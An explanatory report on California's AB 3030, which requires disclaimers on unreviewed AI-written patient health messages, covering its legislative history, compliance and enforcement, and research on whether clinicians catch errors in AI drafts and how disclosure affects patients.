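# How California's AB 3030 on AI-written patient messages was carried out and received

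## What AB 3030 requires and its place among California's 2024 AI bills

AB 3030, a California law, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and no clinician checked it, and to explain how to reach a human being. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or speech. Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the State Assembly from Whittier, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2025, as Harvey (2025) reported for California Black Media.

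### Whom and what the law covers

AB 3030 is a single section of the state's Health and Safety Code, section 1339.75. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), puts the duty on four kinds of covered providers: health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and the offices of group practices. A health facility admits patients for 24 hours or longer, and examples include hospitals, nursing facilities and hospices. A clinic provides outpatient medical, dental, optometric or podiatric care, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April. A physician's office means a doctor practicing alone, and a group practice means two or more physicians in a partnership or corporation. The duty does not apply to insurers writing to their members, the companies that build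 the AI, or general-purpose chatbots that patients consult at home.

The Legislature defined generative AI as AI that can "generate derived synthetic content", including text, images, audio and video. Committee staff adapted that wording from President Biden's executive order on AI, but dropped a phrase about emulating the characteristics of input data because a system may take in text and produce a picture. They also distinguished generative AI from predictive AI, which uses smaller, more specific datasets to make recommendations and forecasts, such as Netflix suggesting a show. AB 3030 therefore does not apply to a hospital program that only calculates a patient's risk of readmission, even when the score matters to the patient's care, but it does apply to a letter about the score that generative AI writes to the patient.

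The message must also contain patient clinical information, meaning information about the patient's health status. Appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters do not count. The law covers both spoken and written messages.

A message that meets these conditions must carry a disclaimer telling the patient that generative AI produced it. In letters, emails and other occasional messages, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. Committee staff included portal messages in this group, which are sent through the online account attached to a patient's medical record. In video and in continuous online exchanges, such as chat-based telehealth, the disclaimer must be displayed prominently throughout. In audio, it must be spoken at the start and again at the end. The Legislature did not prescribe any wording.

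The message must also include clear instructions for reaching a human. An April 2024 draft required that person to be a health care provider. The final text also allows an employee of the facility or practice, or an "other appropriate person", so a receptionist's phone number would seem to be enough.

AB 3030 exempts a communication from both the disclaimer and the instructions if a human licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. State licensing authorities, including the medical boards, enforce the law.

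### One lab result, four messages

Suppose a clinic's blood test shows that a patient has high blood sugar, and the patient wants to know what that means.

If the clinic's chatbot explains the result and no clinician reads the explanation, the clinic has to provide both the disclaimer and the contact instructions, because the chatbot is generative AI and a blood sugar reading is information about health status. The disclaimer has to stay on the screen throughout the chat because a chat is a continuous online exchange.

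If a doctor at the clinic reads the same draft, finds it sound and sends it as a portal message, the clinic does not have to include a disclaimer or contact instructions, even if the doctor changed nothing. The patient may therefore not know that AI wrote the message. The reviewer must be licensed, as a doctor or nurse is, so an unlicensed office manager's review would not qualify, however careful it was. The Legislature did not define "read and reviewed", and Ninan pointed out in *Health Care, AI, and the Law* soon after the signing that the required level of review is unclear.

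A voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation, might instead phone the patient to ask about thirst and tiredness. Symptoms are also information about health status, so the agent must say that it is AI at the start and end of the call and explain how to reach a person. The review exemption is of little use here because a clinician cannot review what the agent says in a live conversation before the patient hears it.

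Finally, the clinic's system texts the patient a reminder about Tuesday's appointment. The law requires nothing, even if generative AI wrote the reminder and no human saw it, because scheduling is an administrative matter. Messages that mix administrative and clinical information are less clear-cut. If the reminder also mentioned the high reading and asked the patient to fast before the visit because of it, it would carry information about health status. Including a disclaimer for the whole message would be safer.

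### Calderon's case for the bill

Calderon argued for the bill mainly on grounds of trust. In her fact sheet, reproduced in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), she says that health care is personal and that patients often need months to trust a provider. She says generative AI lets clinicians personalize care further, but patients may "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and what happens to their information. She did not want that confusion to deter people from care they need.

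She made much the same case in person before the Assembly's health committee on 9 April 2024. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2024), records her telling members that pilot programs across the state were already testing generative AI to help clinicians write to patients. She named one at UC San Diego Health, which had built the technology into MyChart, a platform for messages between patients and providers. She said patients should know whom they are communicating with so that they can have confidence in their care. She brought no witnesses, and nobody spoke against the bill. The California Hospital Association, which had taken no position, raised a concern about a committee amendment that removed language protecting hospitals and providers from liability. The committee passed the bill 13 to 0.

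Calderon's choice of example looks a little awkward in hindsight. She described the pilots as tools to assist clinicians, but the Legislature later added an exemption, so the final law requires no notice if a clinician reads each draft before it goes out.

The privacy committee's staff were more concerned about hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to produce convincing but false statements. They imagined an AI medical assistant telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol. They thought a disclaimer would let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they read. This purpose differs somewhat from Calderon's, because a notice that makes a patient double-check a chatbot's dosage advice may not make the patient more confident in the clinic. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Calderon's written statement to the same committee mentioned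 accuracy as well as trust.

Legislators spent little time on such points. CalMatters' *AB 3030* (2024) lists six committee hearings and floor sessions, with about eight minutes of discussion in total. The Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines most of the state's physicians, supported the bill, and its staff identified no opponents. A web search turns up no public statement from Calderon about the law since it took effect, though newspaper archives may hold one.

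### The other AI bills of 2024

AB 3030 was one of many AI bills before Newsom that September. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) puts the number he signed in 30 days at 17 but lists 18, which is also the count in MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Several deal with sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and digital replicas of performers. A few put duties on developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires them to build disclosures of AI origin into their systems' output. But the new laws mostly regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, as MultiState observed.

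The companion health law, SB 1120 by Senator Josh Becker, concerns utilization review, in which a health plan or insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. Reports that insurers' algorithms were wrongly denying care had alarmed Becker, according to Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care*. His law requires a human physician to oversee any denial or modification of care when a plan decides on advance approval, and the software must work from the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

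SB 1120 is stricter than AB 3030 in two ways. It covers algorithms and other software of any kind, while AB 3030 covers only generative AI. It also requires human judgment, whereas AB 3030 lets a clinic send patients AI-written messages that no human has checked, as long as it tells them that AI wrote the messages.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Most of the public argument that year was about SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that was meant to prevent catastrophes and that Newsom vetoed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it, would at first have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some costly modifications of such models.

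Before training a model of this size, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

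Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

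Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, the day after he signed AB 3030. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as expensive ones. The bill also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI was heading, and he worried about the bill's effect on innovation. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

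Newsom was partly right about model size, because a small model can give a patient bad advice as easily as a large one. But SB 1047 was not aimed at that kind of harm. His complaint that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" is also weaker than it sounds, because the duties fell on whoever trained the model, not on whoever used it for a routine task. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* defended the bill on this point, promising that companies building applications would have little or no new duty. A clinic that used one of the largest models to send appointment reminders would have had nothing to do under SB 1047.

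AB 3030 is close to the kind of regulation Newsom said he preferred. It applies in a sensitive setting and to sensitive information, and a clinic has the same duty whatever the size of the model behind its chatbot. In the veto message, he pointed to "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had just signed, though he did not name AB 3030.

Still, a duty on the users of AI cannot replace a safety duty on its developers. AB 3030 applies only when a message goes out, and it requires no changes to the model. The clinic in the example above could send a wrong explanation of the blood sugar result with a proper disclaimer at the top and comply fully with AB 3030, though malpractice law is a separate matter. SB 1047 would have applied before training began, and could have kept a dangerous model from reaching any user. It would not have helped the patient with the blood test,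 since bad advice to one person falls far short of a critical harm. California could have had both laws without much overlap.

Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

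## How providers complied and what regulators and lawyers advised

A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health can comply with AB 3030 in two ways. It can send the messages without a clinician reading them, if it includes the disclaimer and contact instructions, or it can have a licensed clinician read each one and leave both out. It can also use both methods, for example by labeling its chatbot and reviewing its portal messages.

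### Labeling and reviewing in practice

Labeling is mainly a job for software, which has to place the notice correctly in each kind of message, every time. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in a note to clients, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), that each covered message needs its own notice, even if the patient has had AI-written messages before. A clinic therefore cannot rely on a single notice on an intake form.

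The software must also distinguish clinical messages from administrative ones. A clinic that doubts its software can do this reliably could label every message AI writes, since AB 3030 does not forbid extra notices.

A clinic whose chat program cannot display a permanent notice will need to have its vendor change the program or find another vendor. Morgan Lewis warned developers to expect such requests. Wang's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, written for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also said the law might place indirect obligations on developers. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* advised providers to work with vendors on the updates and to prepare standard wording for email, chat and video.

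Labeling also takes some staff time, because someone has to answer patients who follow the contact instructions. A receptionist may take the call, but a patient asking whether the chatbot was right about her blood sugar will eventually need a clinician.

Review requires less of the software, which only has to hold each draft until a clinician releases it, but it adds work for staff. The reviewer must hold a license or certificate under the part of California's Business and Professions Code that governs the health professions. A nurse, pharmacist or psychologist qualifies, and the reviewer need not be the patient's own doctor. Medical assistants help with incoming messages in many practices, but they do not qualify because California does not license them. The summary for members in the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the exemption as review by "a medical professional",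 which a manager could easily take to include medical assistants.

Reading every draft can also use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, nearly all drafts needed editing and time savings were inconsistent. A clinic may still prefer review because, unlike a disclaimer, it catches errors. Only labeling will work for live chat and phone agents.

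AB 3030 does not require clinics to keep records showing that they labeled AI-written messages or had a clinician read them. Labeling is easy to prove because the notice is part of the message. Proving that a clinician read a message is harder, and some of the lawyers' advice deals with that problem.

### Official guidance

The Medical Board's notice to physicians, printed in *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, follows the law almost line by line. It usefully adds that audio communications include voicemails, so even a short recorded message about a test result needs both spoken notices. The Board did not suggest wording for the disclaimer or explain how closely a clinician must read a draft for it to count as "read and reviewed."

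In an August 2026 analysis of another bill, staff of the Medical Board of California wrote that the Medical Practice Act, the state's main law on physicians, does not require specific notices to patients about the use of AI. They added that AB 3030, a separate law, does impose disclosure duties, and that privacy laws may apply when a physician records a visit.

AI note-taking software listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's notes. AB 3030 does not cover notes for the chart because they are not a communication to the patient, so a patient who objects to the recording has to rely on privacy law. AB 3030 does cover any summary the same software writes for the patient to take home.

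Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two advisories on 13 January 2025, one for health care and one for businesses generally. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025), he reminded companies that existing state laws, such as those against discrimination, could apply to AI, and he pointed out new AI laws that had taken effect on 1 January. In the health care advisory, he urged providers to be open with patients about using their information to train AI and about AI's role in decisions on their care. He did not cite AB 3030 there, although it was the state's newest law on telling patients about AI and had taken effect less than two weeks earlier.

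AB 3030 applies to messages, so it does not require a doctor to tell a patient that she consulted an AI system about a diagnosis if she then explains the diagnosis in her own words. Bonta wanted patients to know about that kind of use as well, but an advisory only gives the Attorney General's view of existing laws and cannot add a duty to them.

### Where the lawyers went beyond the statute

Law firms wrote much of the practical guidance, most of it in the three months between the signing and the start date. It is largely accurate. Fox Rothschild's short checklist stays close to the law's text, and Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024) aptly describes the messages that need a disclaimer as "unvetted". The mistakes and additions mostly concern the review exemption, where they matter most because the exemption determines whether patients are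 told about the AI at all.

The clearest case is in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide whose California chapter came from ArentFox Schiff. According to the chapter, a clinician who reviews an AI-written message "must document the review and any modifications made". The exemption in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) is a single sentence that does not mention documentation. The requirement is also missing from ArentFox Schiff's earlier note to clients and from the chapter's own later discussion of the exemption. The firm seems to have mistakenly presented sensible advice as part of the law.

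The advice to keep records is still worth following. If a regulator asks why a message about a biopsy had no disclaimer, the clinic will want to show that a clinician read it. A saved copy of the draft with the doctor's changes is much better evidence than a computer log, which may show only that the doctor opened the draft and pressed send four seconds later. But a clinic without such records has not broken AB 3030 if its clinicians did read the messages.

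Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024), in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare*, wrote that the exemption covers messages a clinician has "reviewed and approved". The statute's wording is "read and reviewed". The difference will seldom matter, since a clinician who sends a message has presumably approved it. It could matter if a nurse read a draft and objected to it, but the system sent it anyway. Read literally, the statute would still exempt the clinic, though legislators can hardly have wanted that.

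The same lawyers, from the firm Sheppard Mullin, urged providers to strengthen their review so that it does not become a "rubber stamp". The Legislature set no minimum for how long or how carefully a provider must review a message, but a medical board might well decide that a glance is not a review. Until a board or court rules on the question, clinics cannot know how much review the exemption requires, and the safest course is to assume that it requires real attention.

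Morgan Lewis, Duane Morris and the Chambers chapter all describe the clinician reviewing the message before it is sent. The statute does not mention timing, but this addition is surely right. The disclaimer has to be in the message when the patient receives it, so a later review cannot excuse leaving it out.

Two smaller points in the legal guidance could mislead a hasty reader. Metnick and her co-authors listed check-up reminders among the administrative messages that need no disclaimer. This is fine for an annual physical, but a reminder about a diabetes check reveals a diagnosis. Fox Rothschild explained that review removes the need for a disclaimer but added that contact instructions "also should be included", which might wrongly suggest that a reviewed message still needs them.

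The Chambers chapter also overstated Bonta's advice. It says his advisories require providers to notify patients when AI is used in diagnostic or treatment decisions, but he had only said what providers should do. AB 3030 contains no such rule, and the Medical Board's staff found no general notice requirement in the Medical Practice Act either.

ArentFox Schiff also suggested a written protocol on which messages need human review, training for staff, and an explanation to patients of what the disclaimers are for. AB 3030 requires none of these, but a clinic would struggle to comply reliably without the protocol and training, because staff who do not know which messages need review may send some with neither human review nor a disclaimer.

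### What health systems tell patients

The best-documented practice in California is older and stricter than the law. The UC San Diego Health pilot that Calderon described to the health committee began in April 2023, the year before she introduced AB 3030. In the pilot, run with Epic Systems, the company behind MyChart, GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages and physicians edited them before sending. About two months after the pilot began, the university reported in *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*, a UC San Diego Today article, that the health system clearly marked these messages as automatically generated and reviewed by a physician. The health system began marking them after an ethics review by its AI committee.

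The label reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*. Some committee members had doubted that disclosure was necessary, because doctors already use other shortcuts when they write and mentioning AI might worry patients. The committee chose disclosure partly because patients might notice that a reply did not sound like their doctor.

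The label, as Becker's quotes it, uses the phrase "generated automatically" and never mentions AI, so a patient could take the message for a form letter. UC San Diego Today's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication*, the university's own account, describes a notice that AI generated the reply. The vague wording causes no legal problem here, because a physician has read the message and the label is voluntary. On an unread message, the same words might well not meet AB 3030's requirements.

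UC San Diego Health kept the label even after it was clearly optional under AB 3030. In *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (May 2025), Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, all from UC San Diego, called on professional organizations to help write national guidelines. They added that hundreds of other institutions had adopted the same drafting tool without clear guidelines on telling patients about it.

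UC San Diego Health is probably not typical, because it was among the first health systems to use the tool and its leaders publish research on it. ClearHealthCosts (2024) quoted a *New York Times* report that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using MyChart's drafting feature, and that officials at several of those systems acknowledged not telling patients. These figures are national and come from before the law took effect, but they are still relevant because a California hospital can lawfully use the feature without telling patients as long as a licensed clinician reads each reply.

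Stanford has also tested AI drafts, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). These tools are well suited to AB 3030's exemption for messages reviewed by a licensed provider, since the clinician already has to open the draft to send it. A health system that used one before 2025 may have had little to change when the law took effect, beyond making sure that the sender was licensed.

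Other kinds of message may have needed more work. A practitioner wrote in RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* in late 2025 that AB 3030 had led many organizations to look more closely at how they produce after-visit summaries, discharge instructions and portal messages. The concern was that smooth automated language could differ from what the clinician had recorded. This is one person's observation, and the article names no hospitals and gives no figures. It also opens with a note that its author used AI tools and that a human edited the result. The observation is still plausible, because discharge instructions are clearly about a patient's health and hospitals had less reason before the law to ask which sentences came from a machine.

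### Penalties and enforcement

AB 3030 has no penalties of its own, as Duane Morris noted. The Legislature instead made violations subject to the sanctions that already applied to each kind of provider. It had considered both harsher and milder approaches. An amended draft would have made a violation a crime. *California AB 3030*, Wrigley's two-page summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes a committee analysis saying that providers would not face licensing consequences solely for leaving out a disclaimer, but that analysis described an earlier version of the bill. Under the final text, a physician who violates the law falls under the jurisdiction of the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board.

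Wrigley says health facilities face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and possible suspension or revocation of their permits. The figure probably comes from a general rule on hospital penalties, reproduced in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 1280.3*. This section is among the enforcement provisions that AB 3030 refers to, which begin at section 1275. The Chambers chapter gives the same amount but cites sections 1425 to 1429, which are not among those provisions.

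The $25,000 fine is a maximum, and a hospital would rarely face a fine close to that for a missing disclaimer. The state health department may not fine a hospital for a minor violation. For other violations, it must consider the risk to the patient, the hospital's record, whether the violation was willful, and whether the hospital found and fixed the problem itself. If the department counted each message as a violation, a hospital whose chatbot sent 1,000 unlabeled messages could in theory owe $25 million, but these limits make such a fine very unlikely. The maximum rises to at least $75,000 when a hospital's failure to comply has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death. Bad medical advice could do that, but it is harder to see how a missing label would.

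Clinics could be fined far less than hospitals for the same missing disclaimer. Under *Health and Safety Code section 1229*, as published by Public.Law, the department first notifies the clinic of the problem and agrees with it on a correction plan, which the clinic must post publicly. The department charges a penalty, of up to $50 a day, only if the clinic misses the deadline. A clinic that was a month late would owe about $1,500 at most. ArentFox Schiff warned that clinics could also face action against their licenses.

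Physicians risk discipline against their licenses, which may worry them more than a fine. Morgan Lewis reported in December 2024 that the two medical boards expected to let people report complaints on their websites but had no date yet.

AB 3030 might also be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that break other laws. According to the Chambers chapter, Bonta's office has warned that companies whose AI violates privacy law may face penalties under that law. A prosecutor could try the same argument against a hospital that ignored AB 3030. Patients would find it harder to sue, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and patients seldom lose either by reading an unlabeled message.

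The Medical Board's August 2026 analysis mentions no discipline under AB 3030, though its staff were writing about another bill and had little reason to mention it. The state health department, CDPH, publishes its penalties against hospitals, so a fine under AB 3030 should eventually appear there. An absence of discipline or fines would not show that providers comply, because a patient who receives an AI-written message without a disclaimer will usually assume that a person wrote it and have no reason to complain. Even a suspicious patient cannot tell whether a clinician read the message, which would make it lawful without a disclaimer. An inspector would have to ask the provider which messages AI wrote and who read them, and AB 3030 does not require providers to keep a record of either.

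## Whether patients should be told when a clinician has reviewed the message

The review exemption was a late addition to AB 3030. For two months in the spring of 2024, the bill would have required clinics to tell patients in a single notice that AI had written a message and a clinician had reviewed it. The Senate replaced that rule with the exemption at the end of June, three months before Newsom signed the bill.

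### How the exemption entered the bill

The 11 April 2024 version of AB 3030 required a disclaimer on all AI-written responses that reached patients online or by telephone. If a provider had reviewed an online response, the provider "may indicate" that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. Providers could therefore reassure patients by mentioning the review, but they still had to disclose the use of AI.

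Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed changing "may" to "shall", and Calderon agreed. From 25 April, the bill required the disclaimer on a reviewed written message to mention both the AI and the human. The staff wrote that patients should know when a trusted provider is "on the other end of a communication" and when AI has produced it. A reviewed draft involves both, so the combined label would have described it accurately.

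The Assembly passed this version on 20 May by 71 votes to 0, according to Open States, a website that tracks state bills. The Senate kept the label when it amended the bill on 18 June. On 26 June its health committee voted 11 to 0 for further amendments, and the bill's 27 June text replaced the label with the exemption. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes on 31 August by 75 votes to 0.

The combined label had applied only to written communications, but the exemption has covered every kind since it first appeared. A nurse can therefore remove the need for a disclaimer by listening to an AI-generated voicemail before it goes out, as she could by reading a letter. The enacted text repeats the June sentence word for word.

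The Medical Board of California's August 2024 analysis could mislead readers on this point. Its staff described the June version as exempting "written communications" that a provider had read and reviewed, but two pages later described it as requiring the combined label on reviewed written messages. The bill never contained both rules at once. The paragraph about the label matches one in the Board's May analysis of the April version, so the staff probably carried it over by mistake. The word "written" also does not appear in the bill's exemption.

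In May, the Board's staff recommended supporting the bill partly because it "increases patient awareness of how their care is delivered." They also cited guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards that licensees should have to be transparent about their use of AI. The Board still supported the bill in August, but its staff did not discuss whether the exemption had weakened either reason.

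### The arguments over the exemption

The hospitals and doctors who gained most from the exemption said little about it in public. In a joint letter of 12 August 2024, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the Senate Appropriations Committee that they were neutral on the bill as amended on 27 June. They thanked Calderon for the discussions and the latest amendment, and acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from" their providers or from AI. They did not explain why a clinician's review should settle that question, which a patient might well ask about an AI draft that a clinician had reviewed.

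Metnick and colleagues wrote that several state medical associations backed the exemption because they feared that providers would otherwise be discouraged from using AI that saves them time. A doctor might avoid a drafting tool if each reply had to open with a notice that made her look inattentive. The telehealth trade group ATA Action (2024) wrote to Calderon in support of the bill in late July, a month after the exemption was added.

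Another argument against requiring a notice is that a doctor who sends a message is responsible for its contents, whoever drafted it, and her licensing board can discipline her for bad advice. Patients do not expect a notice when a doctor uses a template or signs a reply that a nurse prepared. The California Hospital Association made a similar argument in 2026 against a different bill, AB 1979, saying that medical standards and licensing boards already govern professional judgment.

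This argument is good but incomplete. A doctor's responsibility matters mostly after something has gone wrong, and it helps a patient only if somebody notices. The argument also leaves out patients who have no complaint about accuracy but want to know whether their doctor chose the words. Calderon argued for the bill by saying that patients should know whom they are communicating with, and a patient who receives a reviewed AI draft does not fully know.

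Ninan read the exemption as a sign that legislators worried more about AI replacing a provider's judgment than about AI assisting it. That seems right, but AI only assists judgment if the reviewer exercises it, and the law does not ensure this because it leaves "reviewed" undefined. Metnick and her co-authors warned providers against rubber-stamping and mentioned a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. A patient who has heard that California requires notices on AI-written messages may take a missing notice as proof that her doctor wrote the reply.

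Whether patients should be told therefore depends in large part on how well clinicians catch an AI's mistakes and how a notice affects the patients who read it. Researchers can study both questions.

### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and asked them to edit each reply before "sending" it. Four drafts contained significant errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis,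 a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four flawed drafts. At least 13 missed any given error, and only five noticed the problem in the child's case. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to a summary of the study, the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterward, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

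After the same kind of review, a California clinic could have sent all of these replies without a disclaimer or contact instructions. The April version of the bill would have kept those instructions on reviewed messages, and they might have helped the child's parents.

A clinic can use a saved copy of a doctor's edits to show that she read a draft, but not that she checked its medical content. Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in.

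The simulation was small and used fictitious patients. A doctor in a real clinic might catch more errors because they know the child and the family history, or fewer because they are answering messages late at night. The simulation also measured only how often physicians passed on an AI's errors, not how often they make their own when writing unaided. It is strong evidence that physicians can miss a dangerous mistake when reading a draft, but a poor basis for estimating how often that happens in California.

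Evidence from working clinics is more favorable to review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025), by Hu, Guo and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, covers 23 American studies, seven of them in live medical record systems. In three of the live pilots, clinicians started from the AI's draft 12 to 20 percent of the time on average, though the figure in one of these pilots rose to 36 percent in a later phase. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied 10,679 replies and found that physicians spent more time reading when they had access to drafts. Examples showed physicians keeping the AI's pleasantries while rewriting the substance.

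Clinicians who discard four drafts in five are not approving them automatically, but these figures do not show how many errors remained in the drafts they used. Hu and colleagues finished their search in April 2025 and did not include the simulation by Biro and colleagues, but they did find evidence that drafts need checking. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. They also found some evidence that checking works. In a small study with retina specialists, replies that combined an expert's work with the AI's scored best overall for quality.

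In a much larger 2026 study of the drafts themselves, Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). They built a tool to compare AI-written replies with real ones and tested drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", as quoted in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). The study shows why someone should read the drafts, but it doesn't show whether busy readers notice what is missing.

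Most of the studies in the Irvine review used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes would not necessarily make clinicians' review more effective. Biro and colleagues pointed out that people become more complacent as an automated system becomes more reliable, and suggested that the physicians in their study may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were fine.

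Patients could still be safer overall. Suppose only one draft in 100 contained a serious error and doctors missed nine out of ten of those. Fewer than one in 100 messages sent to patients would then contain a serious error, compared with about 15 in 100 in the simulation. But nearly all of that safety would come from the AI's accuracy and very little from the doctor's review. It would be hard to explain why a message nobody had read needed a disclaimer when an equally accurate one that a doctor had glanced at did not.

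### What disclosure does to patients

The medical associations' worry would be more justified if notices upset patients or made them distrust good advice. Researchers at Duke University tested part of this in late 2023 by surveying members of a patient advisory committee, of whom 1,455 responded (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*).

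Each respondent read up to three invented exchanges: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply. The researchers randomly attributed it to a human, to AI or to nobody, so some attributions were false. This let them separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its stated author.

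The respondents preferred the AI's replies, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale of satisfaction and by 0.43 points on how cared for they felt. But a notice that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no notice, and by 0.13 points compared with a notice that a human had written it. 78 percent were satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, compared with 81 percent when there was no notice. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on how serious the topic was.

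This experiment comes close to the situation that AB 3030 exempts, because two physicians had checked the AI's replies and made only minimal changes. The drop of three percentage points is small, and worth accepting to tell patients the truth. It may not even be a drawback, since the privacy committee's staff wanted patients to read AI-written messages with some skepticism, and slightly less satisfied patients may read more carefully. The researchers did not measure how carefully patients read. They also did not measure trust in the doctor over time, which was closer to Calderon's concern.

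Respondents were about equally satisfied with replies that carried a human's name and replies with no notice. Cavalier and colleagues suggested that people may assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a reviewed AI draft without a notice has much the same effect on a patient as one that falsely names the doctor as its writer. The assumption also seems hard for patients to correct on their own, since patient advisors in one pilot in the Irvine review could not tell whether AI or a human had written 76 percent of messages.

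The Duke team concluded that health systems should disclose AI use, because patients have a right to relevant information about their care and already know less than their clinicians. In a follow-up survey, 893 respondents ranked five possible notices. The most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Like UC San Diego Health's label, it doesn't use the term AI. The researchers had written all five notices to make patients comfortable, so the ranking shows which wording people liked but doesn't measure whether they understood it.

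The sample was also older, more educated and more female than the public, and it came from one health system in North Carolina. None of the respondents was waiting for an answer about a scan of their own. The whole field has this gap. Hu and colleagues found that none of their 23 studies had involved patients who received AI-drafted replies during a pilot.

Surveys are clearer about what people say they want. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 72 percent said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The share was 68 percent among adults under 30 and 76 percent among those 65 and older, according to Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*.

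Pew also found that 80 percent wanted to know if AI helped explain their lab results, and 56 percent wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment, a task AB 3030 doesn't cover. The public apparently wants much broader disclosure than the Legislature required.

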